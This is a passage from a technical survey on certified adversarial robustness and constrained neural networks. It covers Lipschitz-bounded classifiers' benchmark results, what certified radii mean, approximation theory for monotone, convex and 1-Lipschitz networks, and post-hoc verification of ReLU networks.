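| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's results, presented at ICLR 2026, still appear to be the highest as of December 2026. The exception is the larger radius without generated images, where AOL is ahead but has the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.95% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, a standard small image classifier. LipNeXt nearly matches this, but it has more than 40 times as many parameters and needed the generated images. The best unconstrained networks, which first train on far larger image collections, exceed 99%. But the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 0.28% when attack algorithms could change each image by up to 0.5.

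### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is much harder, with 1,000 classes and larger images. Hu and colleagues trained separate versions of LipNeXt for radii of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
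| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Unconstrained networks had passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet by 2021, so Lipschitz-bounded networks still trail by more than 30 percentage points in clean accuracy. At the smaller radius, BRONet trained with two million generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's.

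### What drove the gains

Training with generated images made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, raising BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points. The choice of layer mattered much less. Lai and colleagues trained similar networks with seven types of layer, all with generated images, and got certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3%.

The generated images come from a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. However, Hu and colleagues (2023) scored these images with an ordinary classifier and discarded the worst 20%. That classifier had first trained on 940 million other photographs, so the results with generated images depend indirectly on outside data.

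In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) found that generated images help most when a network does much better on its training images than on test images. This also explains why LipNeXt needed generated images when it was made larger. Without them, increasing its size beyond 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy.

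Width, the number of channels per layer, has helped more than depth. To measure both, Hu and colleagues trained versions of LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes for radius 1:

| Layers | Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

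Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, and each doubling added more than 3 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 32 layers to 128 also quadruples the parameters but added only 0.6 points, all of it between 32 and 64 layers. With the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 layers did best, though networks with 8 or 128 layers were less than 1.5 points behind.

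LiResNet had stopped improving much earlier, at about a dozen blocks. The explanation suggested in the 2023 paper is that the bound on each block is slightly too high and these errors multiply with depth, so deep networks are flatter than they need to be. This can't be the whole explanation, because LipNeXt also stops improving, even though its blocks preserve the length of the gradient.

The wide networks became practical to train because enforcing orthogonality took less compute. On a machine with eight H100 chips, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is less than a tenth of the size. At equal size, LipNeXt is only slightly better on CIFAR-10, where a version with 64 million parameters reaches 71.2% certified accuracy, compared with 70.6% for BRONet.

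Changes to the loss function have also raised certified accuracy. Without generated images, BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 2.3 points higher than LiResNet's. When Lai and colleagues added their changes one at a time, the new loss accounted for 1.3 of those points and the new orthogonal layer for 0.5.

### How much more data would help?

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, training longer on the smaller subsets so that every network got the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Extra computation on the same data helped much less.

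The increase can't continue at this rate, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, the curve had already begun to flatten. Generated images probably also help less than new photographs. The four million used for BRONet made its training set about 80 times larger, which is more than six doublings, but accuracy rose by 7.7 points instead of the 30 expected at this rate.

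Brau and colleagues doubt that generated data can be scaled indefinitely. They cite a study of networks trained on attacked images, without certificates. The best of these networks reaches 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images. The study predicts that reaching the accuracy plateau of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

### What a radius of 0.141 or 1 covers

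As the previous section showed, a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, equals a change of less than one brightness level in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, which nobody would see. A radius of 1 covers a change of 4.6 levels in every value, which is still hard to see. It doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, because a pixel has three colour values, and changing each from 0 to 1 is a distance of √3, or 1.73.

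The same radius allows a smaller change per pixel in a larger image. ImageNet classifiers often use images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly over these, a distance of 1 changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness level, and a distance of 0.141 changes each by less than a tenth of one.

Many changes that wouldn't confuse a person are far outside these radii, even in a CIFAR-10 image:

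- Brightening every pixel by a tenth of the full range is a distance of 5.5.
- Adding a white sticker of 3 × 3 pixels to a black background is a distance of 5.2.
- If the left half of an image is black and the right half white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes a whole column of 32 pixels, a distance of 9.8. Rotating it by five degrees is a distance of about 8.

The network may still classify such images correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A certificate at these radii is therefore useful against tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, but offers almost no guarantee when the camera moves or a cloud changes the lighting.

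A certificate can be much too cautious, even for the type of distance it measures. Chiron and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of up to 128 and could certify only 0.8% of test images at a radius of 0.141. Yet the network stayed correct on 33% of test images under attacks of up to 0.5. A better attack might change some of these predictions, but many are probably stable without a certificate to prove it. In the same tests, an ordinary network trained on attacked images stayed correct on 62%, compared with 53% for the best Lipschitz-bounded network. So a user who doesn't need proof may get more robustness from an unconstrained network trained this way.

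### Stable but wrong

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can have one too. If a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog with a certified radius of 0.5, the certificate is valid, and it proves that no change to the photograph smaller than 0.5 would correct the mistake.

Certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it leaves out wrong predictions, whatever their radius. Researchers can calculate it because they know the correct answers for the test set. Someone using the network on a new photograph sees only the prediction and its radius, and the prediction may be wrong even if the radius is large. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of ImageNet test images, and there is no reason to expect all of those predictions to have small radii.

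Users need calibrated probabilities to judge whether a prediction is likely to be right. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Tightly bounded networks tend to be badly calibrated because their scores are so close together. Chiron and colleagues' network with L = 1 was right 63% of the time, but its average confidence was 23 percentage points lower.

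Their method, LiST, adjusts the Lipschitz bound L during training. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then divides L by T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and the bound tightens. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from very different starting values. The calibration error fell below 1 point, with 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Adding an offset to the loss, as described in the previous section, raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and kept the network well calibrated, but lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%.

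### Constraint, loss or data?

Researchers disagree about why Lipschitz-bounded networks lose accuracy. One explanation is that the constraint leaves the network with too little capacity to represent a good enough function. Hu and colleagues took this view in a 2023 paper, reporting that even large versions of LiResNet couldn't overfit the CIFAR-10 training images.

To support the claim that capacity is the problem, Lai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training loss when the Lipschitz constant is small. The bound also depends on the length of the images as vectors. For CIFAR-10 images, which have lengths above 10, and the score gap of 0.2 needed to certify at 36/255, the bound is negative. Every network satisfies a negative bound, so the theorem doesn't show that capacity is the problem here.

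Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, attribute the lower accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks to the loss function instead. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, so the constraint alone can't reduce clean accuracy. They also replaced the labels in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, with random ones and trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% training accuracy. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so fitting them takes a very flexible network. With a well-chosen temperature in the loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

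However, dividing the scores also shrinks the gaps between them, so high clean accuracy can come with tiny certified radii. As Chiron and colleagues raised L from 4 to 128, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, clean accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.6% and certified accuracy fell from 62.1% to 0.8%. Prach and Lampert built a single architecture that reaches either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss, but no known loss gives both.

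Prach and Lampert argue that 1-Lipschitz networks are short of training data rather than capacity. They trained such networks for 3,000 passes without the usual alterations to the images between passes. One network classified almost all its training images correctly with a certified radius of 1, so it had enough capacity to fit them robustly, but it did much worse on test images. The versions of LiResNet that seemed to lack capacity may not have trained long enough.

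A constructed example shows how robustness can require more data. Each input has 20 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns. A 21st coordinate is a tiny number whose sign matches the label. An ordinary classifier can predict the label from that sign alone, but a tiny change to the input can erase the sign, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each pattern separately. A training set of 16,384 examples covers at most one pattern in 64. On the remaining patterns, robust accuracy averaged over all such rules is at most 50%, which limits the overall average to 50.8%.

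CIFAR-10 is partly like this. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. The faint patterns that remain are useful for ordinary accuracy, but a small change to the image can overwrite them. When they kept only the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy and a robust one 35%.

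The evidence suggests that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is limited mainly by too little training data, since generated images bring large gains and LipNeXt overfits without them. Capacity still seems to matter on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, because wider versions of LipNeXt kept improving without extra data. Prach and Lampert expect capacity to matter on CIFAR-10 too if its training set were a few orders of magnitude larger.

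## Can a constrained network represent every function that has the property?

A constrained architecture is meant to exclude functions that lack the property, but many architectures also exclude some functions that have it. For example, ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't fit the capped loan curve, although it is monotone. More data or longer training can't help when no setting of the weights produces the right function.

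An architecture can represent a function if some setting of the weights computes it exactly. It is a universal approximator for a class of functions if it can come arbitrarily close to every function in the class, usually on a bounded region. An ordinary network needs only one hidden layer, if wide enough, to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, according to theorems from the late 1980s cited in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026). Constrained networks often need more layers to approximate every function that has the required property, and some can't do so at all.

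### Monotone functions

Sill proved in 1997 that min-max networks can approximate any monotone function f with bounded slopes. Such a network can be built by placing a grid over the region and giving each grid point p its own group of planes. The group contains the constant f(p) and, for each input i, a steep plane f(p) + s(xᵢ − pᵢ). The group's maximum equals f(p) when every xᵢ ≤ pᵢ and rises steeply once any xᵢ exceeds pᵢ. If s is large enough, the minimum over all groups lies between f(x) and the value of f at the next grid point up. On a fine grid, these two values are nearly equal.

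The first results for layered networks with non-negative weights used threshold units, which output 0 below some level and 1 above it. According to Sartor and colleagues, the construction in Daniels and Velikova (2010) needed more hidden layers as the number of inputs grew, and Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) showed that four layers are enough for any number of inputs. A threshold unit is flat everywhere except at its jump, so gradient descent can't train it.

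Sartor and colleagues' four-layer result, mentioned earlier, uses trainable activations instead. The three hidden layers can use any non-decreasing activations that level off on alternating sides, such as ReLU (on the left) and min(0, x) (on the right). Combining these two gives an approximate step:

max(0, 1 + min(0, αx − ½)).

This function is 0 up to x = −1/(2α), rises in a straight line, and is 1 from x = 1/(2α) onwards. With α = 10 it rises between −0.05 and 0.05, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. Replacing every threshold unit in Mikulincer and Reichman's network with such a pair would already give a universal approximator, but with eight layers.

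The four-layer proof builds a network that passes through any finite set of monotone data points. Suppose f is 0.2 at (1, 0), 0.5 at (0, 1) and 0.9 at (1, 1). If one point has a higher value than another, it must be larger in at least one input, since otherwise f would not be monotone. The first layer uses these inputs to tell the points apart. Here x₂ separates the first point from the other two, and x₁ separates the second from the third:

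p₁ = max(0, 2x₂ − 1) and p₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − 1).

The second layer marks each point that has a higher one after it:

q₁ = min(0, p₁ − 1) and q₂ = min(0, p₂ − 1).

At the first point q₁ is −1, and at the two later points it is 0. Similarly, q₂ is −1 at the second point and 0 at the third. The third layer turns these marks into steps:

r₁ = max(0, 1 + q₁) and r₂ = max(0, 1 + q₁ + q₂).

Now r₁ is 1 at the second and third points only, and r₂ is 1 at the third point only. The output layer adds up the increases, 0.2 + 0.3r₁ + 0.4r₂, which gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the three points. No weight is negative, so the network is monotone everywhere.

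We can approximate a whole function f by using the points of a fine grid as the data. Inside a grid cell, both f and the network lie between f's values at the cell's lowest and highest corners. If those two values differ by at most ε, the error is at most ε.

Four layers are enough, but they may have to be very large. Mikulincer and Reichman also proved that some monotone functions have reasonably small unrestricted threshold networks, while any monotone network that approximates them needs exponentially many neurons as the number of inputs grows. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar gap for logic circuits, where some monotone functions have fairly small circuits with NOT gates but need far larger ones without them. Negative weights, like NOT gates, allow non-monotone intermediate results that help to compute a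 monotone function.

### Functions that are both monotone and convex

ReLU networks with non-negative weights compute only monotone, convex functions, and not all of those. The maximum of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), is monotone and convex, but Bakaev and colleagues prove that these networks can't even approximate it. A risk score that depends only on the worse of two measurements has this form.

In a ReLU network with non-negative weights, raising an input never lowers a hidden value, so it can switch ReLUs on but not off. Each active ReLU adds a non-negative amount to the output's slope in each input, so raising an input never lowers these slopes. The gain from raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must therefore be at least as large when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0. The network cannot represent max(x₁, x₂), whose gain is 1 when x₂ = 0 and 0 when x₂ = 1.

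Suppose the network is within ε of the maximum at all four corners of the unit square. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 then increases its output by at least 1 − 2ε when x₂ = 0 and by at most 2ε when x₂ = 1. Since this increase can't shrink as x₂ rises, ε must be at least ¼. The plane (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ¼ achieves this error, so, as with the loan curve, even the largest network can do no better than a flat surface. Bakaev and colleagues also show that the average error over the square can't fall below a fixed positive constant.

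It would be convenient if this rule about slopes, together with monotonicity and convexity, described exactly what the networks can compute. With two inputs it does, at least for piecewise-linear functions without constant terms. With three inputs it doesn't. Bakaev and colleagues' counterexample is

max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ + x₃),

which meets all three conditions, although no ReLU network with non-negative weights computes it. A complete description of the functions these networks can represent is still an open problem.

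### Convex functions need depth

Input-convex networks avoid this problem because their weights on the raw inputs can be negative. As shown earlier, they can compute the maximum of any number of affine functions if their depth is unlimited. They can therefore represent every convex piecewise-linear function exactly and approximate the other convex functions.

Input-convex neural networks (ICNNs) may need many layers, however. Bakaev and colleagues prove that an ICNN needs exactly n − 1 ReLU layers to compute the maximum of n numbers, so ten numbers take nine layers. An ordinary network can find the largest of ten numbers in four rounds by comparing them in pairs and passing the larger of each pair to the next round. It computes each max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). From the second round on, b is a hidden value from an earlier comparison, which an ICNN can't subtract.

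This explains why the tournament fails, but another method might work in an ICNN. To rule that out, Bakaev and colleagues translate functions into shapes. For a maximum of linear functions, they plot the coefficients of each function as a point. For max(x₁, x₂, x₃), the points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of a triangle. The maximum of two numbers gives a line segment, and the maximum of four gives a tetrahedron. In general, the maximum of n numbers gives a shape with n corners called a simplex.

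Each operation in an ICNN changes the shapes in a simple way:

- Multiplying a function by a positive weight scales its shape.
- Adding two functions adds their shapes, by adding every point of one to every point of the other.
- Applying ReLU attaches the point 0 and fills in the space between it and the shape.

An ICNN can also add any linear function of the inputs, which tilts the graph without changing its curvature. By subtracting a linear function before a ReLU and adding it back afterwards, the network can put a kink anywhere.

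Adding shapes can't produce a triangle from anything simpler. Two segments in different directions, for instance, add up to a parallelogram. If a triangle is a sum of shapes, each one is a smaller copy of the triangle or a single point, and the same is true of every simplex. A ReLU must therefore have attached the last corner of the simplex for n numbers.

The other n − 1 corners were already present before that ReLU. They form a face of the earlier shape, and this face is the simplex for n − 1 numbers. Following only this face back through the network gives an ICNN that computes the maximum of n − 1 numbers with one fewer ReLU layer. Repeating this until one corner is left takes n − 1 steps, so the network must have had at least n − 1 ReLU layers.

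The gap can be large even with few inputs. Bakaev and colleagues also construct convex functions of three inputs that need arbitrarily deep ICNNs. The corresponding shapes are solids covered with a mesh of triangles. If we work backwards through the network, undoing each ReLU removes at most one corner and the triangles around it, and undoing an addition can't break up a connected mesh. Taking apart a mesh with m corners requires a number of layers at least proportional to √m.

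Networks with non-negative weights throughout have a similar problem, even with functions they can represent. Suppose a warehouse's net deliveries on successive days are x₁, x₂, …, and its stock can't fall below zero. If the warehouse starts empty, its stock after n days is

mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁), with m₀ = 0.

A ReLU network with non-negative weights needs n layers to compute this exactly, so a month of deliveries takes about 30.

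All these depth results are about exact computation, so a shallower ICNN may still approximate the function well enough in practice. The required depth also depends on the use of ReLU. Bakaev and colleagues report that if each unit can output the larger of two hidden values directly, the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of n. The tournament then needs no subtraction, and the network is still convex.

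### Two layers are enough without the constraint

For several years researchers suspected that the tournament was also the shallowest method for ordinary ReLU networks. Bakaev, Brunck and others disproved this by computing the maximum of five numbers in two ReLU layers instead of three, and a computer-assisted search then extended this to 12 numbers. In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for the maximum of any quantity of numbers. Every continuous piecewise-linear function is a sum of such maxima with plus and minus signs, so two layers can represent all of them. One layer can't, because it can't compute the maximum of three numbers.

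The proof uses the same shapes, but an ordinary network can subtract them as well as add them. One ReLU layer can produce slanted boxes, and a second can attach a point to a box to make a pyramid. Brunck and colleagues add and subtract many pyramids so that everything cancels except the simplex and some pieces of lower dimension. Those pieces correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so the same method can deal with them.

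Using fewer layers in this way can require an enormous number of neurons. Zimmermann (2026) simplified the construction, using AI tools to search for a computer-checked proof. The paper, *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives a formula for the construction's size. The table compares ways to compute the maximum of ten numbers. The ICNN and the tournament use connections that skip layers.

| Network | ReLU layers | ReLUs |
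|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights throughout | impossible | – |
| ICNN | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, tournament | 4 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, Zimmermann's construction | 2 | about 1.25 trillion |

This two-layer network is too large to be practical, though a smaller one may exist. For ten numbers, the ICNN's nine layers are a modest tradeoff for convexity. The tournament's depth is also the smallest possible for ordinary networks with whole-number weights. The two-layer networks need fractional weights, and Brunck and colleagues' direct construction divides by n!, which is 3,628,800 for ten numbers.

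### Approximating Lipschitz functions

ReLU networks that are kept 1-Lipschitz by limiting the norms of their weight matrices can't approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, because they lose slope even on the absolute value. Networks that sort their hidden values can approximate all of these functions, at least for one way of measuring distance.

The main tool is the restricted Stone–Weierstrass lemma of Anil and colleagues. It applies to a collection of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region that meets two conditions:

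- If f and g are in the collection, so are max(f, g) and min(f, g).
- For any two points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in the collection equals a at x and b at y.

Such a collection contains functions arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function.

The proof fits a target f at two points at a time. For a fixed point x and each other point y, some function in the collection equals f at both points, and it is below f + ε in a neighbourhood of y. Because the region is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the minimum of the corresponding functions is below f + ε everywhere. This minimum still equals f at x, so it is above f − ε near x. Repeating this for enough points x to cover the region and taking the maximum of the resulting minima gives a function that is above f − ε everywhere and still below f + ε.

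Affine functions with a slope of at most 1 already satisfy the second condition, so a network only needs a way to take maxima and minima. A GroupSort layer provides both by sorting the outputs of two networks that run side by side. Anil and colleagues use this argument to show that GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

Running two networks side by side requires copying the input. Copying doesn't increase distance when it is measured as the largest change in any one input, but it multiplies Euclidean distance by √2. Brau and colleagues note that the theorem uses the first measure, and that extending it to Euclidean distance, which most certificates use, is not immediate.

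Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove a Euclidean version for residual networks. Their layers have the same form as the convex potential layers described earlier:

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and τ between 0 and 2.

Such a layer can sort two numbers even though it uses ReLU. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, τ = 2 and b = 0, it turns (f, g) into

(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)) = (max(f, g), min(f, g)).

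For example, (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). The lemma then shows that these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

This first theorem doesn't quite provide a guarantee by construction, because it puts no limit on the matrix that feeds the input into the network and covers only the networks that are 1-Lipschitz. In a second theorem, Murari and colleagues place norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers. Every part of the network then has a simple limit, and the approximation result still holds, even if the width stays fixed while the depth grows.

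### Limits when any input can change

Measuring distance by the largest change in any one input suits attacks that can alter every pixel by a small amount. For this distance, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that changing the activation isn't enough if it still acts on each number separately. When such networks approximate the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, their error somewhere is at least

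½ − 1/(2d).

With ten numbers this is 0.45. Always answering ½ gives an error of 0.5, so the network is hardly better than a constant.

The maximum of two numbers x and y is (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2. A network with absolute-value activations can compute either term, but adding them requires two weights of 1. This exceeds the limit that keeps the network 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ distance, where the absolute values of the weights entering a neuron can add up to at most 1. In Euclidean distance, the absolute value is enough, because rotating its inputs and outputs turns it into MaxMin.

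The same limit affects classification. Suppose the task is to detect whether any pixel is white in an image of d black or white pixels. Some 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify every image at a radius of ½. Zhang and colleagues show that a network of the restricted type can't certify every image at a radius larger than 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for a handwritten digit image with 784 pixels.

MaxMin networks avoid this limit, but only if they are deep. With M layers, their error on the maximum of d numbers is at least ½ − 2^(M−2)/d, however wide they are. For 784 numbers and four layers, this is 0.495. Some functions with yes-or-no inputs need a depth proportional to the number of inputs. This is because weights don't help compute these functions exactly, so the network reduces to a circuit of two-input logic gates. With M layers, fewer than 2^(M+1) gates contribute to each output, whereas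 most functions of d inputs need roughly 2ᵈ/d gates.

The GroupSort theorem places no limit on the number of layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) had already contrasted this with the classical theorems for ordinary networks, where a fixed depth is enough. Zhang and colleagues show that for MaxMin and this distance, no fixed depth works for every number of inputs.

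A different kind of neuron computes the distance between its input and a stored point w, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. If every coordinate of w is −C for a large number C, subtracting C from this distance gives exactly the largest input. Two layers of these neurons can represent any function of yes-or-no inputs. Zhang and colleagues combined them with sorting and certified 93.4% of handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, while a GroupSort network's certified accuracy was trivial.

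### More than one output

The theorems above cover networks with one output, but a classifier usually has one per class. With Euclidean distance, the lemma doesn't directly extend to several outputs, because taking the larger value in each position can break the Lipschitz bound. For example, the functions (x, 0) and (0, x) of a single input x are both 1-Lipschitz, but their maximum is (x, x) for positive x, which has a slope of √2. If distance is instead measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, a list of outputs is 1-Lipschitz whenever each output is.

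Papers differ on whether the Euclidean case is solved. Murari and colleagues state that their first theorem extends to several outputs, but Brau and colleagues, in a later paper, describe the general case as unknown. Both could be right, because the first theorem does not limit every layer. It therefore seems to be open whether an architecture that is 1-Lipschitz by construction can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs.

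### A bounded slope allows any decision boundary

With two classes, one score is enough, and its sign gives the predicted class. A limit on the score's slope does not force the boundary between the classes to be simple. For any boundary, however irregular, let s(x) be the signed distance from x to the boundary, positive in one class and negative in the other.

This score is 1-Lipschitz. If x and y are in the same class, moving from one to the other changes the distance to the boundary by at most ‖x − y‖. If they are in different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z, so

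|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

The signed distance s also gives the best possible certificates. If the classifier uses the two scores s/√2 and −s/√2, the pair is 1-Lipschitz and the gap between them is √2 |s|. The formula for the certified radius divides this gap by √2, which leaves |s|, the exact distance to the boundary and therefore the largest radius that any valid certificate can give.

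Since s has a single output, the approximation theorems apply to it. A 1-Lipschitz network within ε of s on a bounded region predicts the same class as s at every point further than ε from the boundary, and the radius it certifies there is at most ε too small.

The argument also works with more than two classes. Each class's score can be the distance to the edge of its region inside that region and zero outside it. Together, these scores form a 1-Lipschitz function that reproduces any set of regions, but they certify only 1/√2, or about 71%, of the distance to the boundary. The approximation theorems for one output don't guarantee that a network can closely approximate this function.

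Béthune and colleagues' argument about dividing the scores showed that the slope limit alone doesn't reduce accuracy. The signed distance also shows that the certified radii can equal the distances to the boundary. But those distances may be very small. If two images of different classes are 0.1 apart and the classifier gets both right, at least one of them has a radius of 0.05 or less.

### Width, training and data

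An approximation theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but the network may be far too large to build. In the four-layer monotone construction, a grid with ten values for each of ten inputs has ten billion points, and the third layer can need almost one neuron per point. Much smaller networks are enough for many functions, but these theorems don't help to identify them.

Training may also fail to find weights that represent the function. The monotone proof relies on very steep steps, which are flat almost everywhere and so provide almost no gradient. Zhang and colleagues note that deep MaxMin networks are hard to train. They also note that earlier work on certificates for this distance used at most four layers, far fewer than their theorem requires for images. Zimmermann gives a formula for the weights of the two-layer maximum, but calculating them for many inputs is intractable.

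Even with a large enough network and perfect training, there may be too little data to determine the function. Suppose all we know is that the true function is 1-Lipschitz, with distance measured by the largest change in any input. If a point is a distance r from the nearest training example, the true value there could be r higher or lower than the fitted value. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for inputs between 0 and 1, every point must be within 0.1 of an example. This takes at least 5¹⁰ examples (almost ten million) with ten inputs, and at least 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) with 20.

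Monotonicity can leave just as much undetermined. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs. In 184,756 cases, exactly ten answers are "yes". None of these cases has all the "yes" answers of another plus an extra one, so a monotone function can give each of them any value, whatever values it gives the others.

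## What does training first and verifying afterwards offer instead?

Post-hoc verification starts from an ordinary network, so it avoids the gaps described in the previous section. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a chosen region, but the proof may take too long to finish.

### How a verifier works

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs,

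f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

and suppose we want to prove that f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x between −1 and 1. This is true, because f is 0 for negative x, climbs to 0.5 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which gives four cases. In each one, f is a straight line:

- If both are inactive, x ≤ 0 and f = 0.
- If only ReLU(x) is active, x is between 0 and ½ and f = x, which is at most 0.5.
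- If both are active, x ≥ ½ and f = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5.
- If only ReLU(2x − 1) is active, x would have to be below 0 and above ½, which is impossible.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search through combinations of logical cases and linear inequalities like these. Mixed-integer solvers do the same with one binary variable per ReLU, as described earlier for surrogates. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so modern verifiers first try to prove the property using bounds alone.

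Interval bounds take the least computation. Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) lie between 0 and 1, so f is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound doesn't prove the property, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

Linear bounds preserve each ReLU's dependence on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(2x − 1) is at least β(2x − 1) for any β between 0 and 1. With β = ¼, the terms in x cancel and leave f ≤ 0.75. This bound is better, but still above 0.6.

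Branch and bound now splits the problem at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, f is at most 0. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) equals x, and β = ½ gives f ≤ 0.5. This proves the property with one split, without going through all four cases.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the latest verification competition, passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, adjusts slopes such as β by gradient ascent, and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

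A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is much faster, but it may return "unknown" even when the property is true, as one that stopped at 0.75 would. In practice a complete verifier also has a time limit, so it can return "unknown" too.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Turning one of these problems, 3-SAT, into a network shows why.

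A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies them all. This clause fails only if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. If we subtract one such ReLU per clause from 1, the output reaches 1 only when no clause fails.

But the network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting every input to ½ makes every clause's ReLU zero. The function f from the previous example rules out fractions. Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends, so a second output that adds up f(x₁), f(x₂), … is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 test networks that encode formulas in this general way. Because the right answers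 are known in advance, these networks also reveal bugs in verifiers.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and networks trained for real tasks are often easier than networks built to encode logic puzzles.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of the benchmarks.

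| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
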